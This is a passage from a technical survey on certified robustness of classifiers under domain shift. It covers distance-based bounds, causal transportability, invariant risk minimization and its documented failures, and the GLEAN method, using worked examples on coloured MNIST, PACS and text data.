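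The distance also has to suit the shift. Kumar and colleagues define it as infinite between inputs with different labels, so a domain with fewer 7s is infinitely far from the source. It is also infinite between images that no colour shift can turn into each other. A pure red digit has no green to amplify, so the theorem for colour shifts does not cover the recoloured digits of coloured MNIST. Ordinary pixel distance would be finite but far too large for a useful bound. Repainting a digit can change the image by about 14 in ℓ2 distance, and at σ = 0.25 the formula then gives a lower bound of zero on accuracy. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their predefined distances may not suit more complicated shifts, such as changes in weather patterns or facial expressions.

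With pixel distance, the same theorem covers an attacker who may perturb some images more than others, provided the average perturbation stays within ε. At σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, such an attacker can lower accuracy by at most 16 percentage points. However, the attacker could perturb 1% of the images by 10 each and leave the rest unchanged, and the model could get every perturbed image wrong without violating the bound.

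### Distance as overlap

Weber and colleagues measure distance by how much two distributions overlap. If p and q are their probability densities, the Hellinger distance H satisfies

H² = 1 − ∫√(pq).

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no input in common. The resulting guarantee applies to any bounded loss and does not require access to the model's internals. Weber and colleagues computed it for image and text classifiers as large as EfficientNet-B7, a network trained on ImageNet.

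Certified accuracy fits this framework, although Weber and colleagues describe certificates for single inputs as a separate topic. The loss can be defined as 0 for an input that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r, and 1 for any other input. The average loss is then one minus certified accuracy at radius r, and the theorem limits how far this average can rise.

For a loss that is either 0 or 1, the formula has a simple geometric form. The square root of a probability density behaves like an arrow of length 1, and the integral of √(pq) is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows. Let A be the source certified accuracy, and define the angles a and θ by cos²a = A and cos θ = 1 − H². The guaranteed certified accuracy in the target domain is then

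cos²(a + θ),

or zero once the two angles add up to 90 degrees or more. The table gives some values.

| Hellinger distance | Guarantee if source certified accuracy is 0.95 | Guarantee if it is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

A model that starts at 0.80 has no guarantee left beyond a distance of about 0.74.

These figures are the best possible if all one knows about the new domain is its distance from the source. For example, raising the share of failing inputs in the source domain from 20% to 32%, with nothing else changed, gives a domain at Hellinger distance 0.1 where the pass rate is 0.68. The figures also assume perfect knowledge of the source. In practice, engineers estimate the source loss from a test set, so Weber and colleagues give a version for finite samples. If 80% of 10,000 test images pass, Hoeffding's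 inequality puts the true source pass rate above 0.785 with 99% confidence, and the guarantee at distance 0.1 drops from 0.68 to 0.66.

Weber and colleagues tested the bounds on 100,000 random changes in class frequencies for CIFAR-10 and for Yelp reviews. The measured errors stayed within the bounds but clearly below the upper one, because random changes are seldom the worst case and the bound must also cover every other kind of shift at the same distance. Covering those other shifts loosens the bound even for the earlier classifier of 1s and 7s, whose certified accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.91 when the share of 7s falls from half to a tenth. The Hellinger distance between the class frequencies is 0.32, and at that distance the general bound guarantees only 0.60.

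Another test used a version of coloured MNIST in which colour matches the label perfectly in training and the test set swaps the two colours. Weber and colleagues mixed the two sets in varying proportions and found the certificate quite tight. If a share γ of the mixture comes from the training distribution, then cos θ = √γ, so for a model with no training errors the guaranteed accuracy is exactly γ. The certificate is tight because a classifier that uses only colour has exactly this accuracy, since it is right on the training share and wrong on the rest.

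Each measure of distance handles some shifts badly. Kumar and colleagues object that the Hellinger distance takes its maximum value whenever two domains have no inputs in common. Brightening every photograph slightly could do this, though the Wasserstein distance would be tiny. Conversely, if 1% of a hospital's scans come from a machine that produces completely different images, the Hellinger distance is only 0.07, but the Wasserstein distance may be large or even infinite.

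### Where the distance comes from

All these guarantees have the form "if the target domain is within this distance, certified accuracy is at least this high". Such a statement can be true for every distance even if no one knows how far the next hospital's data is from the source domain.

Sometimes the distance between domains can be bounded from knowledge of the physical process. For example, if two cameras differ only in colour balance and their settings have a known range, that range limits the Wasserstein distance. Otherwise, one needs data from the target domain. Unlabelled data would suffice in principle if P(Y|X), the probability of the label given the whole input, is the same in both domains, because the Hellinger distance then depends only on the inputs. But Weber and colleagues call estimating this distance from realistic data largely an open problem. Changes in class frequency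 are easier to estimate because they require only one number per class.

Without target data, the distance between the training domains can be a badly misleading estimate of the distance to the target. In the usual version of coloured MNIST, the two training domains are at a Hellinger distance of 0.10 from each other, but the test domain, where the colour correlation is reversed, is at distances of 0.54 and 0.63 from them. At a distance of 0.10, the theorem guarantees that a certified accuracy of 0.80 will remain above 0.68, but at the test domain's actual distance from the second training domain, it guarantees only 0.03.

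### What causal knowledge adds to a distance

As in the earlier derivation, if the model's prediction and certified radius depend only on C, and if P(Y|C) is the same in both domains, the Hellinger bound needs only the distance between the two distributions of C. In coloured MNIST that distance is zero because every domain contains the same mix of shapes. The guarantee for a model that ignores colour therefore stays at 0.80, while a bound based on the full data gives 0.03.

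If the image determines C, the distance between the distributions of C is never larger than the distance between the distributions of images. Suppose two images have the same causal factors, with probabilities p₁ and p₂ in the source domain and q₁ and q₂ in the target domain. They contribute √(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) to the overlap when counted separately, and √((p₁ + p₂)(q₁ + q₂)) when merged into one value of C. The second amount is at least as large by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For example, if a red 3 and a green 3 have conditional probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one domain and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other, merging them raises the overlap from 0.6 to 1.

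The total variation bound derived earlier from the same assumptions benefits in the same way. Both bounds still require knowing how the causal factors are distributed. In the handwriting example, where the share of neat digits falls from 80% to 30%, the Hellinger distance between the distributions of C is 0.37 and the guarantee is 0.30, while certified accuracy actually falls to 0.55.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the model uses only C. An engineer cannot confirm this by comparing the encoder's outputs across domains, because the colour-only encoder described earlier also passes that check. The distance between domains must include the label unless P(Y|C) is known to be stable, and without target labels, only causal knowledge can justify leaving the label out.

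### Certifying a representation one input at a time

The same idea can apply to a single input. An encoder may place a photograph and a sketch of the same dog close together, even if their representations are not identical. A certificate around the photograph's representation would then cover the sketch too.

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea in *Certifiable Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Like Zeng and colleagues, they add Gaussian noise to the representation, so the certificate is the usual smoothing radius, measured in the encoder's output space. For part of training, they also focus on the examples with the highest loss, to move the decision boundary away from the data.

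Ye, Zhu and colleagues do not bound the distance between an image and its counterpart in a new domain, so the certificate does not establish that the new domain stays within the radius. They report that on PACS, with σ = 3, certified accuracy begins to fall significantly only at a radius of about 8, and take this as evidence that a large domain shift need not make the certified region disappear. But the size of the radius depends on the scale of the representations. Multiplying all representations and the noise by ten, and adjusting the final layer to match, would turn the 8 into 80 without changing any prediction. The radius also cannot be converted into a radius for the image, because the method does not limit the encoder's Lipschitz constant.

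The method did improve ordinary accuracy. It reached 84.8% on PACS, against 81.5% for ordinary training. On coloured MNIST it reached 58.8%, against 29.9% for ordinary training and 60.2% for invariant risk minimization. These accuracies were measured on particular test domains, and the certificate does not imply them.

### Diagrams of what may change

A distance limits how much a domain may change, without regard to what changes. Transportability theory, a branch of causal inference, instead specifies which parts of a causal model may change and lets them change by any amount. It starts from a structural causal model, in which a function computes each variable from its direct causes and unobserved noise. The function and the distribution of its noise together make up the variable's mechanism. A selection diagram draws an arrow to each variable from its direct causes and adds a special node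 pointing to every variable whose mechanism may differ between two domains. All other mechanisms are the same in both domains.

*Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2024) applies this to classifiers that first reduce the input to a representation. It calls a representation transportable if the source data and the diagram determine the probability of the label, given the representation, in the target domain. A representation is not transportable if two possible target domains are consistent with the same source data and diagram but differ in that probability.

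A stable relation between the full input and the label does not guarantee this, as Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show with a representation that counts how many features are present. For example, suppose that in every hospital the probability of disease is 0.9 when a scan shows only a tumour-like shadow and 0.2 when it shows only a scar. An encoder reports only the number of abnormalities. If shadows and scars are equally common among scans with one abnormality, the probability of disease given a count of one is 0.55. In a hospital where scars make up nine-tenths of these scans, it is 0.27, and the best prediction changes from "ill" to "healthy". The encoder uses only causal factors, but it gives the same output for a shadow and a scar, which imply different probabilities of disease.

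To decide whether a representation is transportable, the method works out which input features the representation's value determines exactly and which it only constrains. It adds the constraint to the diagram as a new variable, then runs an existing algorithm that tries to express the required probability in terms of the source distributions. The resulting formula may combine factors from different source domains, as long as each factor's mechanism is the same in its source domain as in the target.

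This can justify using features that do not cause the label. In a simulated example with four features, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim compared three predictors on a target domain. Ordinary training did only slightly better than guessing, and more data did not help. A predictor that used only the feature with a stable relation to the label did better. The predictor built from the transport formula, which also used non-causal features, did best. For certified accuracy, this means that restricting a model to causal factors is enough to obtain stable predictions, but sometimes reduces accuracy unnecessarily.

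Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that, when no causal diagram is available, a representation is transportable if and only if the probability of the label given the representation is the same in all source domains. The theorem assumes that mechanisms that agree across all the sources also agree in the target, and that any agreement between the sources comes from the causal structure rather than coincidence. In their example of the first assumption, pictures of cats and dogs are taken in one room in spring and summer. If the lighting mechanism is the same in both seasons, the assumption implies that it will be the same in autumn. The same assumption would imply that any mechanism shared by the United States and China is also shared by India, which is much less plausible. A diagram can represent such differences between domains, but drawing one requires enough knowledge of the domains.

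### The worst domain a diagram allows

The causal diagram and the source data often do not determine the target error. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how to find the highest target error consistent with both. The result covers any numerical function of the observed variables, so it could in principle also bound the share of inputs that lack a certified radius.

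A mechanism that may change could take infinitely many forms, but a finite description is enough when the variables are discrete. If a binary variable Y has one binary cause X, every possible setting of the hidden noise amounts to one of four rules: Y is always 0, always 1, equal to X, or the opposite of X. A model therefore only has to specify the joint probabilities of these rules and the rules for the other variables. The search maximizes the target error over these probabilities, requiring the models to reproduce the data from the source domains and to share every mechanism that the diagram marks as unchanged. The maximum is a tight bound, meaning that some domain consistent with the assumptions attains it.

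Images have too many possible values for such a list, so the paper replaces the rules with neural networks. An algorithm called Neural-TR first trains the parts of the model that the source data determine. It then adjusts the remaining parts to make the classifier's error as high as possible while fitting the source data and keeping the shared mechanisms the same across domains. With unlimited data and a perfect search, it finds the same kind of tight bound.

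Jalaldoust and colleagues illustrate the problem with three classifiers on simulated data. Ten binary variables determine the label, except that a hidden factor flips it 20% of the time. The variable W reveals the hidden factor almost perfectly in the two source domains but is pure noise in the target domain. The variable Z is caused by the label and usually equals it in every domain.

| What the classifier uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
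|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z alone | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The causal classifier is stable but far from the best. The classifier that uses Z does better because the diagram guarantees that the mechanism producing Z stays the same.

Neural-TR also searched for each classifier's worst target domain, beyond the one in the table. For the classifier that uses W, it found a domain with 90% error. The true worst case is higher because W's mechanism may change in any way. If W almost always indicated the opposite of the hidden factor, the classifier would be wrong on nearly every input. Like an attack on a single input, the search shows only that the error can be at least 90%. A certificate would require proof that no domain is worse.

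The same search can also guide training. Causal Robust Optimization (CRO) repeats the following steps:

1. Use Neural-TR to find a domain in which the current classifier does as badly as possible.
2. Generate data from that domain and add them to a collection.
3. Retrain the classifier to minimize its highest error on any data set in the collection.
4. Stop when the worst new domain is hardly worse than those already in the collection.

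If every search and every round of training succeeds, and the source data are unlimited, the result is the classifier with the lowest possible worst-case error.

Jalaldoust and colleagues tested the procedure on coloured MNIST with a diagram that allows only the mechanism for colour to change. In the first artificial domain, green was almost perfectly correlated with label 1, so the retrained classifier relied on colour. The next search found a domain with the correlation reversed. Colour no longer helped when the classifier was trained on both domains, so it relied on the shape of the digit. Its worst-case error was about 0.25, the same as for a classifier given only grey images.

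The other methods did much worse. Their worst-case errors, computed with Neural-TR, were 0.95 for ordinary training, 0.65 for invariant risk minimization, and 0.90 for group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the highest error over the training domains. Random guessing would have given 0.5. Jalaldoust and colleagues note that the comparison is unequal because only CRO received the diagram. In this experiment the diagram already identifies colour as the unreliable feature, so the result shows how much that knowledge helps, but is no evidence that an algorithm could have discovered it from the two training domains.

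This method would bound certified accuracy only if the generated domains also reproduced everything that affects the certified radius, including contrast if the model adds its smoothing noise to the image. A diagram that marks only colour as changeable excludes changes in contrast, so the bound would be too optimistic if contrast changes in practice.

### Limiting both what changes and by how much

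*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) combines a causal diagram with a distance. It addresses causal queries, such as how well patients would recover on average if all received a new therapy. The motivating example is applying the results of a city study to a rural region. Classical transportability gives no estimate for the rural region if an unmeasured factor, such as socioeconomic status, makes the effect impossible to identify. It also gives none if nobody has collected rural data, even when a valid formula exists.

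Felekis and colleagues look for one map that turns the source model into the target model, rather than treating each query separately. The map changes only the mechanisms that differ between the two models. An exact map transfers the answers to all queries at once. Such a map does not always exist, even if several individual queries are transportable, because their answers may not fit a single map. In that case the method learns an approximate map by optimising for the worst target domain within a chosen neighbourhood of the source model. It then reports an interval that contains the true answer for every target domain in that neighbourhood.

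Three terms determine how wide the interval must be:

- Transport mismatch is the error that remains because the learned map is only approximate.
- Mechanism shift is the amount by which the functions linking causes to effects may change in the target domain.
- Environment shift is the amount by which the distribution of the unobserved noise may change.

A linear example shows how these errors can add up. Suppose recovery equals twice the dose plus background health, and background health averages 1. At a dose of 3, average recovery is 7. If the map may be off by 0.1, the effect per unit of dose by 0.2, and average background health by 0.3, the answer can be off by up to 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.0, so the interval runs from 6 to 8. The dose multiplies the error in the effect per unit, and Felekis and colleagues use stability constants to account for this kind of amplification.

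An expert who can also state the direction of the expected change can get tighter intervals. In tests on simulated data and one ecological data set, these intervals were several times narrower than the general ones wherever both were informative, and sometimes only they were informative. The intervals contained the true answer in every test where the neighbourhood was large enough to include the actual shift. An expert who draws the right diagram but underestimates the size of the change can therefore get an interval that misses the true answer.

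## Whether causal factors can be learned from several domains

The guarantees so far require either an encoder that keeps C and drops S, or a diagram that marks which features are unreliable. Most data sets include neither, and they label each picture but seldom record the properties that determine the label. Many do record where each picture came from, and most attempts to learn C begin with that information. For example, if a feature's relation to the label differs between two hospitals, it may differ again in a third.

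### When ordinary training relies on a spurious feature

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyzes when a spurious correlation in the training data does harm and when it does not. Each input has one causal and one spurious coordinate, and each coordinate, like the label, is either −1 or 1. A coordinate that equals the label 75% of the time has a correlation of 0.5 with it. The classifier is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and the theorems assume unlimited data.

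If the causal coordinate always equals the label, and the average spurious correlation over the training domains lies between 0 and 1, the classifier gives some weight to the spurious coordinate but more to the causal one, so it makes no errors in any domain. If the causal coordinate instead has a correlation of only γ with the label, and the two coordinates err independently, the classifier's answers follow the spurious coordinate alone once the average spurious correlation exceeds γ. Its error rate in a new domain with spurious correlation ρ is then the causal rule's error rate plus (γ − ρ)/2.

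In coloured MNIST, shape has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, while colour has correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 in the two training domains. The model therefore predicts that a network trained in the ordinary way will rely on colour and classify 10% of the test images correctly. The actual network classified 17.1% correctly.

Relying on a spurious feature can also be harmless, or even help. In Li's simulation, γ is 0.55 and the average training correlation is 0.80. A classifier that follows the spurious coordinate has an error rate of 65% in a domain where the correlation is −0.30, but 15% where it is 0.70. The causal rule has an error rate of 22.5% in both domains. The training data are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which outcome to expect.

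### Searching for a relation that stays the same

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses the fact that a causal model generally keeps predicting well when someone intervenes on the inputs or changes the setting. Its method, invariant causal prediction, collects every model whose predictive accuracy is the same across the available settings. With high probability, this collection includes the causal model. The method also gives confidence intervals for the causal effects.

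The search fits a regression for each subset of the variables in each setting and compares the prediction errors. The number of subsets doubles with every additional variable. The method also requires variables that could plausibly be causes, which rules out single pixels.

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to find stable features in raw data. One of their examples has a cause X₁ with variance σ², an outcome Y equal to X₁ plus noise of the same variance, and an effect X₂ equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. The two domains differ only in σ², which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is X₁ itself in both domains. The best prediction from both variables gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second, and this small difference is evidence that the relation is unstable.

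IRM trains an encoder Φ and a final classifier w. With R_e for the average loss in training domain e, the objective has two levels:

- Choose Φ and w to minimize the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training domains.
- Allow only pairs for which w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training domain separately.

Solving this directly is hard, because checking a candidate encoder means finding the best classifier for it in each domain. The practical version, IRMv1, treats the encoder's output as the final score, multiplies it by a number w, and measures how the loss would change if w moved away from 1:

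minimize Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

If the derivative is not zero, scaling all the scores up or down would reduce the loss in that domain, so the scores are not optimal there. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A calculation for coloured MNIST shows why this should remove colour. With labels coded as −1 and 1 and half the squared error as the loss, the best score for a predictor that uses only colour has size 0.6 in the first training domain and 0.8 in the second. At the midpoint, 0.7, the derivatives are 0.07 and −0.07, so the penalty is positive. For a predictor that uses only shape, the best score has size 0.5 in both domains, so the penalty is zero. Without the penalty, colour has the lower total loss, 0.51 against 0.75. With it, shape has the lower total once λ exceeds about 24.5. If colour were equally reliable in both training domains, both derivatives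 could be zero and no value of λ would help.

In the experiment, IRMv1 reached 66.9% accuracy on the test domain, close to the 73% of a network that saw only grey images. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings partly by its accuracy on the test domain. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared loss, most IRMv1 runs still beat ordinary training, but the run that best met the training objective had a higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero.

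### A zero penalty for a predictor that uses colour

Kamath and colleagues also found that IRMv1 can increase a model's reliance on colour. They reduce coloured MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. The shape bit differs from the label 10% of the time in every domain. The colour bit differs from the label 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test domain. They use half the squared error as the loss and assume unlimited data.

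The full two-level objective gives every image a score of 0.8 or −0.8, depending on its shape. Requiring only a zero derivative in each training domain, which is the limit of IRMv1 for large λ, gives a different predictor. Shape still determines the sign of the score, but its size is 0.956 if colour agrees with shape and 0.294 if it does not. In the test domain, this predictor has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the full objective.

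The argument for IRMv1 fails at the step that replaces the condition that no other classifier does better with the condition that rescaling all the scores does not help. For squared error, the best score for a group of images is their average label. In the first training domain, that average is 0.946 where colour and shape both indicate label 1, so the score of 0.956 is slightly too high. The average is 0.385 where only shape indicates label 1, so the score of 0.294 is too low. Shrinking all the scores would reduce the loss for the first group and increase it for the second, and these effects cancel, as they do in the second training domain, where the averages are 0.929 and 0.5. Adding more training domains does not change the result as long as colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each.

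When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these proportions, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, rather than worse. Training did not solve the objective exactly, which may have made the failure less severe.

Sampling noise can also change which predictor is learned. In one example with three domains, shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time in each domain, while colour disagrees 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. When the data match these proportions exactly, the zero-derivative condition leads to the shape predictor. Shifting the proportions by at most half a percentage point leads instead to a predictor that outputs zero for every image.

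Kamath and colleagues prove a positive result for the full objective with squared or logistic loss. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and the domains form a family whose probabilities are analytic functions of parameters that range over a connected open set. Then for almost every choice of two or more training domains, an encoder that is invariant across them is invariant across the whole family. Continuous dependence on the parameters is not enough, because the probabilities could start to vary differently outside the training range.

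### How penalty strength affects a feature's weight

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, use Landau's theory of phase transitions from physics to predict how a feature's weight responds to different penalties. In their simplest model, this weight is the product of two trained parameters. Let a be the strength of the feature's correlation with the label and v the variability of its relation to the label between domains. Let μ be the strength of the ordinary penalty on large parameters and m the curvature of the loss. The final weight is

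(a − √(μ(μ + λ₂v))) / (m + λ₄v),

or zero if the numerator is negative. Here λ₂ is the strength of a penalty that grows with the square of the parameters when they are small, and λ₄ that of a penalty that grows with their fourth power.

For example, if a = 0.7, μ = 0.1, and m = v = 1, the unpenalized weight is 0.6. The quadratic penalty removes the feature at λ₂ = 4.8. The quartic penalty at the same strength reduces the weight to 0.10, and it does not remove the feature at any finite strength. A perfectly stable feature has v = 0 and keeps its weight under both penalties.

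IRM's penalty is mainly quartic, so at moderate strengths it weakens a spurious feature without eliminating it. Its higher-order terms can make the weight change direction or drop sharply as λ grows. Wang and colleagues observed the predicted patterns in the simple model and in small neural networks. With 256 training samples per domain instead of 8,192, the penalties damaged stable features at lower strengths, as one would expect if sampling noise makes those features look variable.

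The penalties that most reliably removed the spurious feature and kept the stable one used the true value of v, which Wang and colleagues knew because they had generated the data. Observations from finitely many training domains do not determine v without further causal assumptions.

### More spurious features than domains

Colour is the only spurious feature in coloured MNIST, but a photograph may have hundreds, from lighting to background texture. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) ask how many training domains IRM needs when there are many spurious features. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1 with fixed probabilities. The causal features have a Gaussian distribution centred on y·μ_c, and the d_e spurious features have one centred on y·μ_e. Both μ_e and the variance of the spurious features may change between domains. The input is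 a function of all the features, and they can in principle be recovered from it. Each of the E training domains has unlimited data.

If that function and the encoder are linear, the answer depends on whether E exceeds d_e:

- If E > d_e, then under mild conditions that exclude coincidences, every encoder that satisfies IRM's constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features.
- If E ≤ d_e and the spurious means are linearly independent, some encoder satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has a lower training error than the best predictor based on causal features. IRM's objective therefore favours it.

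The second result holds because spurious features can form a combination that looks stable. Suppose two spurious features have variance 1 and means of (2, 1) in one training domain and (1, 2) in the other. Each feature's mean changes between the domains, but their sum has a mean of 3 in both, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. That classifier is right 98% of the time. If a classifier that uses the causal features is right 84% of the time, IRM's objective does not favor it. In a new domain with means (−2, −1), the classifier that uses the sum is right only 2% of the time. A third training domain with means (2, 2) would have shown that the sum is unstable, since no combination of the two features has the same nonzero mean in all three.

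Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a similar theorem for linear regression. If an encoder of rank r on d input dimensions satisfies the constraint in more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied domains, it does so in every domain. For d = 100 and r = 50, the theorem requires at least 53 domains, but PACS has four.

For nonlinear encoders, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost satisfies the IRMv1 penalty without being invariant. They draw a ball around the spurious means of each training domain, large enough to contain nearly all of its data. Inside the balls the encoder outputs only causal features, and outside them it outputs everything. If the spurious features have variance 1, the share of training data outside the balls is at most

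p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8),

where ε > 1 sets the size of the balls. For d_e = 100 and ε = 2, that is about four in a million, and the penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to p². In a domain whose spurious means are far enough from all the training means and their mirror images, almost every input falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training. If the spurious correlations there are also reversed strongly enough, and the training domains were similar to each other, its error rate is close to 97.5% or higher.

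The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but training may not produce one. Certification also requires an encoder with a small Lipschitz constant, which could not switch abruptly at the edge of a ball. It might still switch gradually in the space between domains, and the theorem does not cover that case.

### When the causal factors settle the label

Coloured MNIST is also unusual because its colours match the labels after the random flips, so colour carries information about the label that shape lacks. Ahuja and colleagues point out that in most data labelled by people, the causal factors contain all the information about the label. They cite earlier experiments in which IRM did no better than ordinary training on a version of coloured MNIST where this is also true.

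Their two-coordinate example shows why. The rule "output 1 if x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 0.75" uses the spurious x₂ but makes no training errors. No classifier can do better than that, so the rule satisfies IRM's constraint even when the encoder passes on both coordinates unchanged. The rule fails when x₂ takes a new value. For x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, it outputs 1 instead of 0.

Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which, among representations that predict equally well, favours the one with the least information. In the example, x₁ alone has two equally likely values, so it carries 1 bit. The sum x₁ + 0.5x₂ has four values and carries 1.47 bits if x₂ equals x₁ 90% of the time, so the bottleneck favours x₁.

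They prove that this works for linear classification when three main conditions hold. A fixed linear rule must determine the label from C, apart from random flips at a constant rate below one half. The input must be an invertible linear mixture of C and S, and the training domains must cover the values of C that occur later. Under some further regularity conditions, the guarantee holds even when S takes values not seen in training. Combining the bottleneck with IRM's constraint also preserves the guarantee in the cases where IRM already had one. However, the bottleneck limits information whether or not it is causal, so a heavy penalty can also remove causal features, as it apparently did for the sketches in PACS.

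### Choosing an invariance, or assuming none

IRM requires the probability of the label given the representation to be the same in every domain. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) argues that this condition suits only some tasks. It instead requires the representation to have the same distribution across domains within each class if the label causes the features, and the same overall distribution if a hidden factor influences both the label and some of its effects. Enforcing the wrong condition can remove the causal signal. In the handwriting example, an encoder with the same output distribution in both domains would have to hide the difference between neat and sloppy digits.

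The method measures how badly a representation violates each condition and shifts weight towards the one it can satisfy while still predicting well. It recovered the correct structure in simulated networks and beat methods with a fixed condition on coloured MNIST. The MNIST result is little evidence that the method chooses the right condition, because an encoder for shape satisfies all three there. The method is guaranteed to identify the structure only if the training domains vary enough to tell the conditions apart.

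In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) assume no relation between the source and target domains. Their motivating case is a diagnostic tool that large hospitals develop and rural clinics use. They consider every candidate classifier with an error rate of at most β in all k source domains. The source data give no reason to prefer one of these classifiers to another, so the learner only has to do about as well in the target domain as the worst of them.

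Coloured MNIST shows how weak this guarantee can be. The shape rule has an error rate of 25% in both training domains, while the colour rule has an error rate of 20% in one and 10% in the other. Any β that admits the shape rule therefore also admits the colour rule, and the guarantee permits an error rate of 90% in the test domain. More images from the same two domains would not change this.

Dwork and colleagues' main result concerns the number of labelled examples. Suppose some candidate has an error rate of at most α in every source domain, with α < β < 1/4. Let d be the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidates is, with d at least 10 log k, and let δ be the permitted probability of failure. In the worst case, the total number of source examples needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

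β/(β − α)² · k(d + log(1/δ)).

If the comparison also includes classifiers that exceed β in a small share s of the source domains, 1/s replaces k. With 1,000 hospitals and s = 10%, this cuts the requirement about a hundredfold, but the guarantee is weaker. A labelled sample from the target domain does not reduce the worst-case requirement until the sample alone is nearly large enough to train a classifier.

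### Tests on text shortcuts

IRM may still work in practice despite its theoretical failures. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* compares IRMv1 with ordinary training on book reviews, news articles and film plots. It creates spurious correlations by letting the label determine which marker word appears in the text, by letting a hidden factor influence both the label and the marker, or by selecting texts so that an existing feature correlates with the label. The correlation differs in strength between the two training domains and is reversed in the test domain. When the label determines the marker, for example, the two match 70% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and never in the test domain.

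IRMv1 had higher test accuracy in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but its accuracy on data like the training data was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower. Its advantage in test accuracy tended to grow with the difference between the two training domains, and disappeared when the domains were the same.

A further test used biographies, in which gender correlates with profession. In the two training domains, a person's gender was the typical one for their profession 99% and 80% of the time. The correlation was reversed for testing. Over ten pairs of professions, IRMv1 raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%, but for attorneys and paralegals it reached only 47%, which is worse than guessing.

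The results were weaker for film reviews with inserted actors' names, which may already have positive or negative associations in a language model. A misleading name reduced accuracy from 76% to 57% with ordinary training. With a strong IRM penalty, it reduced accuracy only from 72% to 67%, but the penalty lowered overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. A milder penalty raised overall accuracy slightly, to 74.5%.

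These tests suit IRM well because each has one main spurious feature, whose strength the researchers varied between the training domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear theorem requires only two domains for one spurious feature, although text does not follow their Gaussian model. The study also trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, which rules out the nonlinear failure. Hospitals and cameras, however, differ in many ways at once, and tests on naturally occurring domains have found no consistent advantage for IRM.

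### What a certified radius shows about the encoder

A certified classifier can use an encoder trained with IRM, as in GLEAN, the method of Qiao and colleagues. The certificates remain valid even if training fails to remove S, because their calculation does not distinguish C from S.

The two-bit example of Kamath and colleagues shows that a predictor can have the same ordinary accuracy in every domain while its certified accuracy varies widely. Suppose the score changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the image, so that the size of the score is a certified radius. The predictor from the full objective has a radius of 0.8 on every image, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 90% in every domain. The predictor that uses colour has a radius of 0.956 where colour agrees with shape and 0.294 elsewhere. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 72% and 67.5% in the two training domains,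 but 9% in the test domain. Its ordinary accuracy is 90% in all three, because shape always determines the sign of its score.

Neither ordinary accuracy in the new domain nor the certificate for any one image would therefore reveal the problem. A predictor based on shape, colour or both could produce a radius of 0.956. Comparing the radii of a red and a green copy of the same digit would show whether colour matters, but a tester would have to suspect colour already and be able to change it without changing the shape.

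## A controlled experiment: GLEAN, a certified classifier trained on causal factors

Qiao and colleagues presented GLEAN at the 2025 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They designed it to keep its certified robustness in new domains by predicting from causal factors alone. It combines two methods described above, using invariant risk minimization to look for the causal factors and Gaussian noise on the encoder's output to produce the certificate. In the experiments, a spurious correlation that holds in the training domains reverses in the test domain.

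The reasoning behind GLEAN splits the probability of a label given an image into two parts: the probability of the causal factors given the image, and the probability of the label given those factors. The invariance assumption covers only the second part. The encoder has to get the first part right, both for images from new domains and for images that an attacker has altered.

### How GLEAN certifies an image

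GLEAN uses the same certificate as Zeng and colleagues: a radius R_z found by adding noise to the representation z, divided by the encoder's Lipschitz constant L. The encoder consists of every layer except the last, which is linear and classifies 100,000 noisy copies of z. As in the earlier work, L = 1, so the radius for the image equals R_z. Each linear layer multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the input without stretching it. To keep the matrix orthogonal during training, Qiao and colleagues compute it from a skew-symmetric matrix A, one whose transpose is −A, with the Cayley transform

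Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

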